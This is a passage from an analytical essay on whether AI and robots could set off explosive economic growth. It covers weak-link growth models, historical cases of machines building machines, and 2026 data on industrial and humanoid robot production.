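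The numbers have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti originally put machines' lead at 5 points or more. Balsinde's summary of their February 2026 talk, in *Past Automation and Future*, mentions explosive growth "with a 75-year delay" and infinite income in about two centuries. By May, Jones's slides showed growth in the faster simulation reaching 7.3% a year in 2030 and 13% in 2040. At 13%, income would double in less than six years. Conversable Economist takes Jones's work to imply modest effects for a decade or two, but that is true only of the simulation in which past trends continue.

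### How far could the last human task stretch?

Binder argues that people would move to the weak links, so he sees room for twentyfold growth even if one task in twenty stays human. Suppose, in the model that Jones and Tonetti use, that machines supply unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. If human work on the other 5% stays the same, output rises 3.6-fold. If everybody moves to those tasks, each gets twenty times as much work, and output rises 72-fold. The model gives Binder's twentyfold figure if people move but tasks cannot replace one another at all, so his estimate is cautious on this point.

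Binder's calculation rests on a less safe assumption about workers, that those freed by automation can do the tasks that remain. An office worker could learn to sort scrap metal in a week, but not to align the optics of a chip-printing machine. If the last tasks need rare skills, most of the freed workers would be no help for years, and the rise would stay closer to 3.6 times than to 20. The calculation also assumes that people keep one twentieth of the work they do now, which is different from one twentieth of all tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81% of tasks, leaving people with 19%. Reducing that to 5% would give each remaining task less than four times as much labour, because most of the workers freed by earlier automation moved long ago.

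Even with the full twentyfold growth, the economy would reach the limit roughly ten years after the start. Twentyfold is a little over four doublings, and on Binder's route from today's economy, the first takes four to five years and the second about two. If nobody had automated the last task by then, growth would slow to the rate at which people could be added to that task or improve at it. Wages for the task would rise steeply, creating an enormous incentive to prevent the slowdown.

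### Childcare and steelworks

Some of the work that people might keep has little to do with making machines. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing tasks such as comforting an elderly patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport for at least several decades. As goods become cheaper, such services take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this cost disease, and it slows GDP growth. Binder accepts that cost disease is real but denies that it would stop the machine-making industries from expanding.

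He is right that the two are compatible. In the two-task formula, let *a* be goods made by machines and *b* be care given by people, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If goods increase a hundredfold and care stays the same, households are only 1.98 times better off. But there are a hundred times as many machines, and those machines can build more. Binder therefore measures physical output instead of GDP, since someone who looked only at GDP could miss most of an industrial explosion.

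The simulations cannot test this reply, because the economy in them produces a single good. People consume some of it, firms invest a fixed 20%, and the rest goes to research, so a weak link in childcare slows the production of machine tools as much as a weak link in machining. An economy that reinvested most of its machine output would behave differently. The slow growth in the simulations is therefore good evidence about average income if human services remain essential, but much weaker evidence about how fast robot factories could multiply.

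Binder's reply fails if the machine-making industries also have weak links, and his input-output tables cannot rule that out. Two of Jones and Tonetti's five examples, rewiring and negotiation, also occur in industry. New factories could be wired to suit robots, which would make rewiring easier than in an old house, but somebody would still have to repair the old power stations and steelworks that supplied the first of those factories.

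### How quickly would people have to leave production?

The equations in Jones and Tonetti show roughly how fast machines would have to take over further tasks for growth to explode despite bottlenecks, as Davidson and colleagues find it can. If machines and workers keep steady shares of income, output per person grows at

0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)

where *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and the 0.5% comes from people getting better at what they do. The table turns this around, at an elasticity of 0.3, to show how quickly the set of human tasks would have to shrink.

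| Output per person doubles every | Human tasks must halve every |
|---|---|
| 35 years | 67 years |
| 10 years | 15 years |
| 5 years | 7.4 years |
| 2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 years |

At the historical rate of decline of 1.7% a year, the share of tasks done by people halves about every 41 years. For output to double every year, that share would have to keep halving every 17 months, falling from 19% to 1% within about six years. If tasks could not replace one another at all, the share would have to halve each time output doubled, as would the share of imported parts in a factory with a fixed supply of imports.

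Lowering the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 makes little difference. Yearly doubling would require the tasks that need people to halve every 1.1 years instead of every 1.4, and both rates are more than twenty-five times the historical one. So Davidson and colleagues are right that fast automation can overcome weak links, but it would have to be very fast, and their model doesn't show that AI will automate tasks that quickly.

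### Is the past a fair guide?

Some estimates are far lower than anything in the simulations. As Jones and Tonetti report, Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and got 0.7 points. After ten years, TFP would be less than 1% higher on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher on theirs. Binder objects that an analysis like Acemoglu's essentially freezes AI's capabilities at their 2023 level. That makes it an estimate of the one-off gain from a fixed set of uses. It may be accurate for those uses, but it doesn't cover what would happen if AI kept taking over new tasks.

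Jones and Tonetti allow for new tasks, and their critics object instead to where their numbers come from. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) accepts their account of past growth, but points out that a growth economist would have recognised the basic parts of their model ten years ago. In the model, every new idea helps with every task, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. The paper suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI instead of with population.

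The point about targeted research carries less weight because the measured automation rate already includes firms' efforts to automate expensive human work, which they had good reason to do throughout the past seventy years. That rate has stayed near 2% a year and has fallen slightly since 2000. The model's single stock of ideas is a more serious limitation. Returns to research on chips have been about fifteen times as high as in the economy as a whole, so a model with separate kinds of research could have a much stronger loop in computing than one that uses the average. Digital workers would matter most if they could do the last human tasks, but adding such workers to the model would mean assuming the answer. According to the critique itself, these extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

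Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that one extension may be unnecessary. The post forecasts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas Jones's assumptions imply the 2040s or later. With that one change, according to the post, Jones's model would produce growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 instead of 13%. The post also claims that general-purpose learning broke the historical trend about a decade ago, too recently to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. This may be true, but the evidence is mainly the growing length of the computer tasks that AI can complete and two papers about robot dexterity. Progress on computer tasks is limited evidence about physical work such as rewiring a building, and even Forethought, which also expects an explosion, thinks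 physical tasks will take longer to automate.

### Where the two camps part

The two camps disagree less about theory than their forecasts suggest. Jones writes that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!", and in his simulations the self-improvement loop dominates once machines have taken over the tasks that limit output. Nobody in either camp claims that growth would stay near 2% if machines could do everything, or that it would stay explosive if production permanently needed human work in fixed supply.

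Jones and Binder disagree about how soon the last tasks will be automated. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 robot car race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Binder's twentyfold growth would allow only about half that time for automating the last task. But self-driving cars had to wait for AI that could learn, and a far richer economy full of AI researchers might not need to wait as long for the next task. The optimists also disagree about what robots still lack. Binder thinks it is control, whereas Bayesian Investor thinks the main problem is now ordinary hardware engineering rather than software. Either might be right about a particular robot, but a date of 2030 deserves little confidence as long as informed people disagree about which part is missing.

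They also disagree about whether any tasks in the industries that make machines will need people for long. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links after 2030 to be things like energy, and expects any remaining human tasks to be ones that expansion doesn't require. Jones and Tonetti's long tail of hard-to-automate tasks comes from averages over whole industries, so it doesn't show which tasks are in the tail. If they are mostly care and teaching, the robot industry could grow while average incomes lagged behind. If they include maintaining furnaces or starting up a new chip plant, the supply of people who can do that work would limit the robot industry too.

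## What do earlier cases of machines making machines show?

Machines have helped make machines for more than two centuries, so we can check these arguments against history. In most of the earlier loops, the pace of growth depended on something the machines could not supply, such as engineers, miners or customers, and growth stayed fairly steady. But over the thousands of years before about 1880, the world economy grew faster and faster, perhaps because richer economies could feed more people, who then had more ideas.

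### Lathes, steam engines and coal mines

A lathe turns a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and it can make parts for other lathes. According to Freitas and Merkle, the roboticist Charles Rosen remarked at a 1981 conference that early lathes could produce parts for better lathes, which produced parts for better ones still. The lathes improved mainly in precision. On a screw-cutting lathe, a long screw moves the tool along the work, so an error in that screw reappears in every screw the lathe cuts, including the one for the next lathe. Around 1800, the English engineer Henry Maudslay and the men he trained found ways to measure and correct such errors, so a lathe could help make a better lathe than itself. Without the engineers' corrections, each lathe would have passed on its errors and added new ones.

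Engines and machine tools also improved each other. In the 1770s, the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a boring machine that cut cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's steam engine. One of Watt's first engines then blew air into a furnace at Wilkinson's ironworks.

The most direct loop was at the coal mines. From 1712, engines designed by Thomas Newcomen pumped water out of mines too deep to drain cheaply in any other way. The engines wasted about 99% of the energy in their fuel, but coal was cheap at the mines, and the deeper mines supplied coal for more engines. British coal output rose from roughly 3 million tonnes in 1700 to 15 million in 1800 and 287 million in 1913. Output grew by an average of 1.6% a year in the eighteenth century and 2.6% a year from 1800 to 1913, so the doubling time fell from about 43 years to 27.

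Growth did speed up, but ten times as many pumps would not have meant ten times as much coal, because miners still cut almost all of it by hand. The engines had removed one limit on output, and the next was the supply of miners. By 1913 the industry employed over a million people.

### Coal in place of land

Steam may have mattered more because it reduced the need for land. Before steam, most energy came from fields and forests, as food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fires. An economy with a fixed amount of land could add people and tools, but each addition produced less than the last.

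Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, measured how much this mattered in England. Their simplest model is

*Y* = *A* × *Z*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *A* is productivity, *Z* is land, *L* is labour and α is the importance of land. If productivity stays the same, wages fall as the population grows, because each worker has less land. Plagues between 1300 and 1450 halved the population, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could hardly have changed. After that, wages were higher than the old pattern implied for a population of that size. From such shifts, the three economists estimate that productivity did not grow at all before 1600, grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

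Even 5% a decade is only half a per cent a year, too little to explain how fast total output grew. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the increase in output growth to a fall in α, which measures how much production depends on land. After 1760, population and capital grew so quickly that land should have become very scarce and rents should have soared. They rose only modestly, which suggests that producers needed land less. If α is 0.5, twice as many workers on the same land produce 41% more, but if α is 0.1, they produce 87% more. These values are only illustrative, but they show how an economy can gain much more from its own expansion once it depends less on a scarce input.

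The online essay *Explosive growth from substitution* applies this history to AI. It compares labour today to land in the past, since the number of workers hardly rises when firms want more of them, and argues that growth could take off if AI replaced labour as coal replaced land. It also says the parallel is incomplete, because labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and because people do a far wider range of things than farmland did, so labour could be much harder to replace.

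The evidence that land mattered less is stronger than the evidence that coal was the reason. Britain also imported more grain, timber and cotton, which came from land in other countries and would have held down English rents too. The growth the essay calls explosive was slow by the standards of this debate, since British output grew by only about 2% a year in the early nineteenth century, a rate that doubles output in about 35 years. The case supports the idea that replacing a scarce input can permanently speed up growth, even when technology improves slowly, but it doesn't show whether output could double in one year.

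### Computers that design chips

In 1971, engineers drew the layout of the 2,300 transistors in Intel's first microprocessor by hand. The largest chips now have over 100 billion, and nobody could arrange or check them without software. Chip design would almost stop without computers, so they are a much clearer case of a loop than robots that carry parts around a robot factory.

Yet for decades the doubling time of chip density stayed at about two years, and the number of researchers had to grow enormously to keep it there. Computers took over drawing, simulation and checking, but people still had to invent new transistors, light sources and materials, and raise the money for each new plant. Without the loop, progress might have slowed much sooner. We can't calculate the loop's gain from the density figures, because we don't know how fast chips would have improved if engineers had designed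 them with worse computers.

The wider economy changed much less than the chips did. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle economists named the Solow paradox. US output per hour had been growing by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. In the mid-1990s, growth rose to nearly 3%, and in most accounts, computers caused much of the increase. After about ten years, growth fell back to roughly its old rate, although chips kept improving.

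Weighting computers' growth by their share of income shows how such a boom can end. Suppose computers receive 4% of income and the amount of computing power that firms use grows by 25% a year. Computers then add one percentage point to growth. If their share drops to 3% and firms add only 10% a year, the contribution is 0.3 points, even though firms have more computing power than ever. (The growth rates are invented, but the shares are close to those that Jones and Tonetti found.)

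So an industry can depend on its own product to improve that product a millionfold without permanently raising the growth rate of the whole economy. US productivity growth did speed up, but only for about a decade, and someone looking at it in 2000 could reasonably have thought a lasting acceleration had begun.

### Robot factories full of robots

In 1981, Freitas and Zachary drew a more hopeful lesson from computers. The price of a given amount of computing had fallen for three decades, and they expected robots that helped make robots to have a similar effect. Their example was a plant that the Japanese company FANUC was about to open near Lake Yamanaka. FANUC planned to make $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year with only 100 supervisory staff. Within five years, it expected to make $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of an ordinary factory's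 workforce. Under that plan, output would have doubled about every two and a half years.

These were plans, but FANUC did become one of the world's largest robot makers. Robotics & Automation News (2017) reported that it had sold half a million robots and was building a factory to raise its capacity from 6,000 a month to 11,000. By the time it made its 750,000th robot, it was producing about 8,000 a month and had thousands of robots working in its own factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics notice *FANUC produces 750000th robot*.

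Accounts differ on how much work those robots do. Modern Machine Shop's *FANUC Announces Production Of 750,000th Robot* refers to "fully automated factories", whereas IFR calls them highly automated. FANUC lists robots that load machining cells, cast and trim motor parts, and remove and measure pressed parts. The FANUC group employs more than 8,000 people, about one for each robot it makes in a month, though many of them develop, sell or service robots, or work on other products such as machine tools.

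FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives a more detailed history of one plant, which makes the metal cabinets for robot controllers. Robots have done the cutting, bending, welding and painting there since 2000. A second building opened in 2011, and a third building of similar size opened in 2016 with 25% more capacity than the second. After engineers refitted the first building in 2022, it had 40% more capacity than the third. Together, the two increases come to 75% in eleven years, or about 5% a year.

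Some of this was feedback in the strict sense, because robots with built-in cameras made the second building more reliable. But most of the changes FANUC describes were ordinary production engineering. People studied where parts waited, moved equipment, added storage and looked for the slowest step.

FANUC clearly had no shortage of robots for its own factories. If 5,000 robots worked there, it could have doubled that number with less than three weeks' output. It had little reason to, because it was already making 3,000 fewer robots a month than it could. Customers wanted a limited number of arms that weld or lift, and each customer had to design a production line around them. Robots have therefore helped make robots for over forty years without setting off rapid growth. This is good evidence that robots making robots is not in itself a warning sign. It is weaker evidence about robots that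 could do most manual jobs, since demand for those might be close to unlimited.

### The lunar factory

In 1979, a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. It calculated that this would take 6,000 years with a factory that could not copy itself, and less than 20 years with one that could. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, said in a speech that year that the technology for self-copying machines was already available and that developing them might take a decade or so.

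The following summer, NASA brought together 65 scientists, engineers and staff for a ten-week study of automation in space. Freitas and Merkle recount that the study's leaders at first avoided the controversial subject of self-copying machines, but Frosch insisted on it and four participants formed their own team. The team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would spread across the lunar surface. Robots would dig up soil and melt some of it into paving, a chemical plant would extract the elements, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

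The seed would make 100 tons of its own components a year. The whole system's growth rate then depends on when new machines start work, as the table shows for two formulas from Freitas and Zachary.

| Years after landing | Each factory builds a complete copy alone | All machines help build the next ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 tons a year | 8,300 tons a year |
| 10 | 51,000 tons a year | 1.2 million tons a year |
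| 18 | 13 million tons a year | About 4 billion tons a year |

In the middle column, a copy does nothing useful until it is complete, and output doubles once a year. In the right column, every machine joins in as soon as it exists, which shortens the doubling time to about eight months. After 18 years, the two columns differ by a factor of nearly 300. Both assume a copying time of one year, which the team chose as a trial value.

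Its calculations about materials are more informative. For each design, Freitas and Zachary worked out how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of itself. Their seed, which uses only 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000. In either case, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply at least 90% of the material. The last few per cent would require processing so much soil that Freitas and Zachary suggested importing that material from Earth, along with vitamin parts such as microelectronics.

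NASA's next leadership did not fund the work. The team had proposed to start with a computer and robot arms that would assemble another computer and set of arms from ready-made sections. Engineers elsewhere did something similar in 2003 with a robot that assembled a copy of itself from a few prepared subsystems in 135 seconds. By 2011, nobody had built a machine that could copy itself from raw materials without help. The NASA study shows that physicists and engineers found no basic contradiction in the idea, and that an informed person could be at least thirty years too optimistic about it.

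### A printer that prints printer parts

RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer invented at the University of Bath, went much further in practice because he did not aim for full closure. The machine prints plastic parts for another printer, people assemble them, and in return it makes things they want. The paper *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, including Bowyer, 2011) reports that the first copy was working by the end of May 2008. The parent printer had made all of the copy's plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the copy printed for itself.

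The RepRap 3D printer made 48% of its own parts, counted individually and excluding nuts, bolts and washers, or 13% with those included. The project's website has since given a figure of 70%, and says that future versions will make circuits but not chips. Owners had to buy the motors, electronics and steel rods. These cost more than printed brackets, so the printer presumably made a smaller share of its parts by value than by number.

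At the start of 2008 there were four RepRaps. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps and machines derived from them, so the number had doubled every three months. This is faster than any growth rate in the industrial explosion debate except those proposed for the explosion's later stages, and it looks like the rapid spread of a machine that copies itself.

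The printing speed suggests that growth depended instead on how quickly new people took up the project. The second version of RepRap contains 1,110 millilitres of printed parts, and it prints about 19 millilitres an hour. It could therefore print the parts for a copy in about 58 hours, so the number of machines could have doubled every two and a half days if printing had been the only limit. Doubling took three months because new people had to hear about the project, spend about €350 on materials and put a machine together. Many of them may not have used printed parts, because companies had begun to sell similar machines with laser-cut frames. Jones and colleagues say they cannot tell how many of the 4,500 machines were copies. A popular new product can spread this fast from a tiny base whether or not it helps to make itself.

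### Ten thousand years of growth

In all these cases, people did the work that machines could not, and the machines could not make more people. For most of history, the economy as a whole could. More output fed a larger population, which had more ideas, which raised output again. The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model in 1993. Suppose each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, so that technology improves twice as fast when there are twice as many people. Suppose also that the population always grows to the number that technology can feed. Then, in the simplest case,

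growth rate of population = *k* × population

where *k* is a constant. Each doubling of the population doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long.

Kremer tested the idea on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. The model predicts faster progress where more people could share ideas. By 1500 the regions ranked as predicted, with the joined continents of Europe, Asia and Africa ahead, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only a few regions and they also differed in their crops, animals and climates.

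Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, according to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* His colleague David Roodman found that a simple curve fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC. If output kept following that curve, it would become infinite by 2047.

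In the richest countries, falling birth rates broke the link from output to population from about 1880. Growth there stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Davidson argues that the feedback from machines and technology alone was too weak to replace the broken link. Instead, a growing number of researchers roughly made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

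AI could restore the loop if more output paid for more AI systems, and those systems produced more ideas. But the comparison with population growth holds only as far as AI can substitute for people. A larger population brought more of every human skill at once, whereas pumps, lathes and chips each relieved one shortage and left others. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He finds stagnation plausible too, because population growth is slowing and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as a result. He also reports a survey in which economists forecast, on average, that output per person would grow 2.1% a year for the rest of the century. The survey's organisers had shown them growth data only for the twentieth century and had not asked about AI.

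A serious objection to the long-run argument is that population figures for dates as early as 5000 BC are rough estimates. Historians extrapolate from a few places and often draw a smooth line between distant dates, which partly explains why the resulting curve is smooth. Davidson himself gives more weight to the recent, better data when he forecasts the near future, though he thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another acceleration.

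Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers of that report, made the related objection in 2020 that the figures may reflect one or two separate jumps, when people took up farming and later industry, rather than a continuous acceleration. If so, we can't predict another jump by extending the past trend, because each jump would need its own cause.

English history cannot settle this. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600, which looks like a jump, but their margin of error also allows for the very slow growth that Kremer's figures imply. At 0.03% a year, productivity would have risen by about 11% between 1250 and 1590, which would be hard to detect in a period when plague halved the population.

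The same estimates do suggest that the loop was slow. In England before the Industrial Revolution, a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and the population took more than a century to recover half its losses after a plague. Feedback this weak could have sped up growth over thousands of years, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the changes within a few decades around 1800, when England was learning to do without more land.

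## How much of the work of making robots and computers do robots do today?

In late 2026, people still do most of the work of making robots and computers, although robots weld, lift and paint in factories around the world, including some that make robots. Nearly all the robots used in production are fixed arms, each doing a narrow range of jobs. Companies are designing humanoids for the jobs people still do. Humanoid sales are growing quickly from a very small base, and many buyers want them for research or to collect training data.

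### Five million industrial robots

The world's factories had about 5.08 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before. They installed 603,000 new robots in 2025, 11% more than they had installed the year before. Since the total grew by only about 420,000, roughly three in ten of the new robots replaced old ones. The growth rates come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), and the more exact totals from DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian report on the same data.

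The stock of robots has slightly more than doubled in seven years, and would take eight years to double again if it grew 9% a year. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is an average rise of about 7.5% a year from the 2025 level, so the federation does not expect growth to speed up.

Almost all of the increase in robot installations in 2025 came from China, where factories installed 354,000 robots, nearly 60,000 more than the year before. Total installations in the rest of the world hardly rose. They increased by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Decisions about where to build factories probably matter more at the moment than better and cheaper robots, which we would expect to raise purchases in most industrial countries. Brazil's car industry roughly tripled its installations, and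 IFR thinks Chinese carmakers' new investments there were the likely reason.

### Humanoids delivered and humanoids promised

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. The research firm IDC counted about 25,000, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000. The counts for Unitree also differ, with about 5,000 robots shipped according to IDC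 and more than 7,000 according to Counterpoint.

National shares are also easy to misread. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) attributes 77.9% of shipments to China, but according to Webtekno's fuller account of the same IDC data, this is the share that Chinese customers bought. Chinese firms made over 95% of the robots shipped.

The three research firms agree that shipments grew roughly four- to fivefold in a year, or doubled every five or six months. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments in all of 2026 and half a million in 2030. Bank of America expects 90,000 and 1.2 million, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Both forecasts imply that the doubling time will lengthen to more than a year. Both are also lower than Epoch AI's 1.5 to 3 million for 2030,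 which assumes nearly unlimited demand.

IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts about 7,000 robots for 2025, far fewer than the 20,000 or more that Wang reported. It includes only robots taller than 140 cm that suppliers sold for professional use, which would exclude a child-sized model such as Unitree's G1. IFR also relies on a sample of suppliers and does not scale the result up to the whole industry.

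Company targets are far larger than anything the companies have delivered.

| Company | Built or shipped | Announced target |
|---|---|---|
| Agibot | 8,400–9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026 | |
| Unitree | 5,000 to over 7,000 shipped in the same period | |
| UBTech | About 900 shipped in the same period | |
| Figure | Over 350 built by April 2026; tens shipped in the first half of the year | 12,000 a year at first, and 100,000 over four years |
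| Tesla | Production began in October 2026; no count published | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 |

IDC's figures put average revenue per humanoid at $29,600, down from $37,000 a year earlier. Part of the fall could come from buyers choosing smaller models, so it doesn't show how much cheaper a given robot has become. Binder puts the price of the G1 at around $13,500 and Tesla's reported target for its full-size Optimus at $20,000. The $30,000 he assumes in his calculation is close to the current average, but he also assumes that each robot can do the work of four people, which the humanoids now being sold can't yet do.

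Few of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use. The Straits Times reports that even carmakers, among the first industrial customers, were testing only a handful or a few dozen in their plants. Smart Analytics Global classes over 70% of shipments in early 2026 as industrial or commercial, up from about 50% a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's forecast that industry and services will overtake entertainment, research and data collection only over the next five years. A humanoid that a carmaker buys to record training data could be counted under either industry or data collection.

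IDC attributes much of the Chinese demand to "robot schools", government-founded centres that train AI for physical work. Robots that record data there meet the first condition for a loop, because the data helps to improve the next generation of robots. But the schools are buying robots in the hope that the training will work, and they have no reason to keep buying if it doesn't.

### Do humanoids build humanoids?

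Figure planned to have humanoids working in its BotQ factory by the end of 2025, but its April 2026 account of the factory describes more than 150 networked workstations, over 50 inspection points and no humanoids on the line. By then, Figure had built over 350 of its third-generation robots. In under 120 days, it had gone from finishing one robot a day to demonstrating a rate of one an hour. Running nonstop at that rate, the line would make 8,760 robots a year, which is below Figure's stated capacity of 12,000. Just over 80% of the robots passed their final tests on the first attempt.

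Much of the faster production came from ordinary engineering. Figure redesigned the robot so that moulds and presses could make parts that it had previously cut from solid metal. Some parts that took over a week on a machine tool now take less than 20 seconds. The first jobs the company automated included greasing gearboxes and picking up, scanning and testing battery cells. A robot does the battery job far faster than a person. Robots therefore help to make robots at BotQ in the same way they have at FANUC for decades.

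Even if humanoids did all the work at BotQ, they would do only the last part of production. Figure assembles its own hands, batteries and actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints), but it buys many of their parts from other companies. It has had to approve hundreds of suppliers, which in turn rely on firms that wind motors, cut gears, make chips and refine metals.

Tesla's humanoids are not building humanoids yet either. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that series production began in Fremont, California, in October 2026 on a former car line. The first robots go to what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy to collect training data before working in Tesla's factories. Reliability remains a major obstacle, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*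 reports that Musk expects refining the robot's AI, mechanics and service life to take until the end of 2027, and that the hands are still the hardest part.

Tesla converted the factory in less than six months. The last cars left the line in early May, Tesla cleared the old equipment in 46 days, and the robot line was running by 21 October. This supports 80,000 Hours' suggestion that car plants could switch to making robots without the usual wait for a new building. But Infobae also reports that Tesla considers Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain for humanoids existed. It was September before Tesla approved three outside companies to mass-produce components.

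The best-documented factory job for a humanoid is in car production. In February 2025, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, wrote that a fleet of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Fortune (2025) asked BMW about the fleet, a spokesman said that only one robot worked in the South Carolina plant at any time, and that it moved parts outside production hours.

The work later became more substantial. BMW Group (2025) confirmed that Figure's robot had helped produce more than 30,000 cars over ten months by placing sheet-metal parts for welding. According to Electric Cars Report, it worked ten-hour shifts and moved over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. That comes to three parts per car, one part every 50 seconds, and 125 shifts in ten months, which is somewhat less than one full-time job in a plant with thousands of employees. The figures do not include how often a person had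 to step in or how quickly a person would have done the same work. BMW was satisfied enough to begin a second project there with Figure's newer robot, and Just Auto reports that BMW is testing a wheeled humanoid at its Leipzig plant for battery assembly and component manufacturing.

Early in 2026, UBTech said its factory humanoids were 30–50% as productive as human workers, and only on certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. A robot that works at half a person's speed can still match their daily output by working two shifts, so it could still be profitable. But a slow robot on an assembly line holds up everyone after it, which may be why early users give humanoids jobs at the edge of the line.

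For computers, the most relevant claim comes from Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia's AI chips. In 2025, the two companies announced plans for humanoid robots to work in Foxconn's new server plant in Houston, where they would help build the computers used to train robots.

### How well can robots handle unfamiliar work?

According to the IFR, humanoids are currently used mostly for specialised applications and often need a person to operate them remotely. A robot that needs its own operator saves no labour. How much work robots could take over therefore depends largely on the AI models that control them.

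Developers train many of these models on recordings of people doing a task by remote control. The model learns to produce the operator's movements from the camera images and often a written instruction. Binder notes that robots trained this way can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

Robots can also be trained in simulation. Figure trained its walking model on thousands of randomly generated terrains, adding camera images so that the robot could see where it was about to step. The robot then climbed real stairs without having practiced on them. Figure gives no success rate, but the result is plausible because a staircase hardly changes when a robot steps on it. Objects that bend, slip or tangle, such as the cables that a worker has to thread through a robot's arm, are harder to simulate.

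In 2025, the Toyota Research Institute published one of the more careful studies of learning from demonstrations. Researchers trained models on nearly 1,700 hours of robot data and evaluated them in about 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Models that had already learned many tasks needed three to five times less data to learn a new one. But people still had to demonstrate the new task, so a factory with a thousand different jobs would need a thousand sets of demonstrations, though each would be shorter.

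In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested an AI model for controlling robots by having it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model was trained on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, along with much larger amounts of other data. The robots could complete long sequences of actions in the new homes, but they made frequent mistakes.

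Later that year the company let a newer model learn from its own attempts and from human corrections. On the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the tasks completed per hour. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These are the developer's own results, and making coffee is very different from repairing a furnace. But they show that robots can now work for a whole shift on some tasks that nobody programmed step by step.

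Factories need much higher success rates than demonstrations do. At the BMW robot's pace, a robot would place 720 parts in a ten-hour shift. If it places 99% of them correctly, somebody has to deal with about seven mistakes per shift, each of which could stop the line. At 99.9%, there would be fewer than one per shift on average. Errors also accumulate over a long task. A robot with a 99% chance of completing each of 100 assembly steps gets through all of them without a mistake only 37% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its errors.

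More data would probably help, but physical data are hard to collect. Office workers produce documents, code and meeting notes as they work, but hardly anyone records the forces in a mechanic's fingers. Musk made a similar point in October 2026 when he compared Optimus with Tesla's cars. Millions of customers supply recordings by driving the cars, but no comparable fleet of humanoids exists. Tesla therefore plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise in its academy.

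Together, 10,000 robots would record as many hours of data in about ten minutes as the Toyota study used in total. If the main problem is too few recordings, control could improve rapidly once the academy is running. But robots that practise in one company's buildings will keep encountering the same floors, lighting and tools, and many of the recordings will be of failures. Physical Intelligence's experiment suggests that the number of different places matters too, so the academy would have to keep changing its tasks and surroundings.

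### Chip plants, data centres and power

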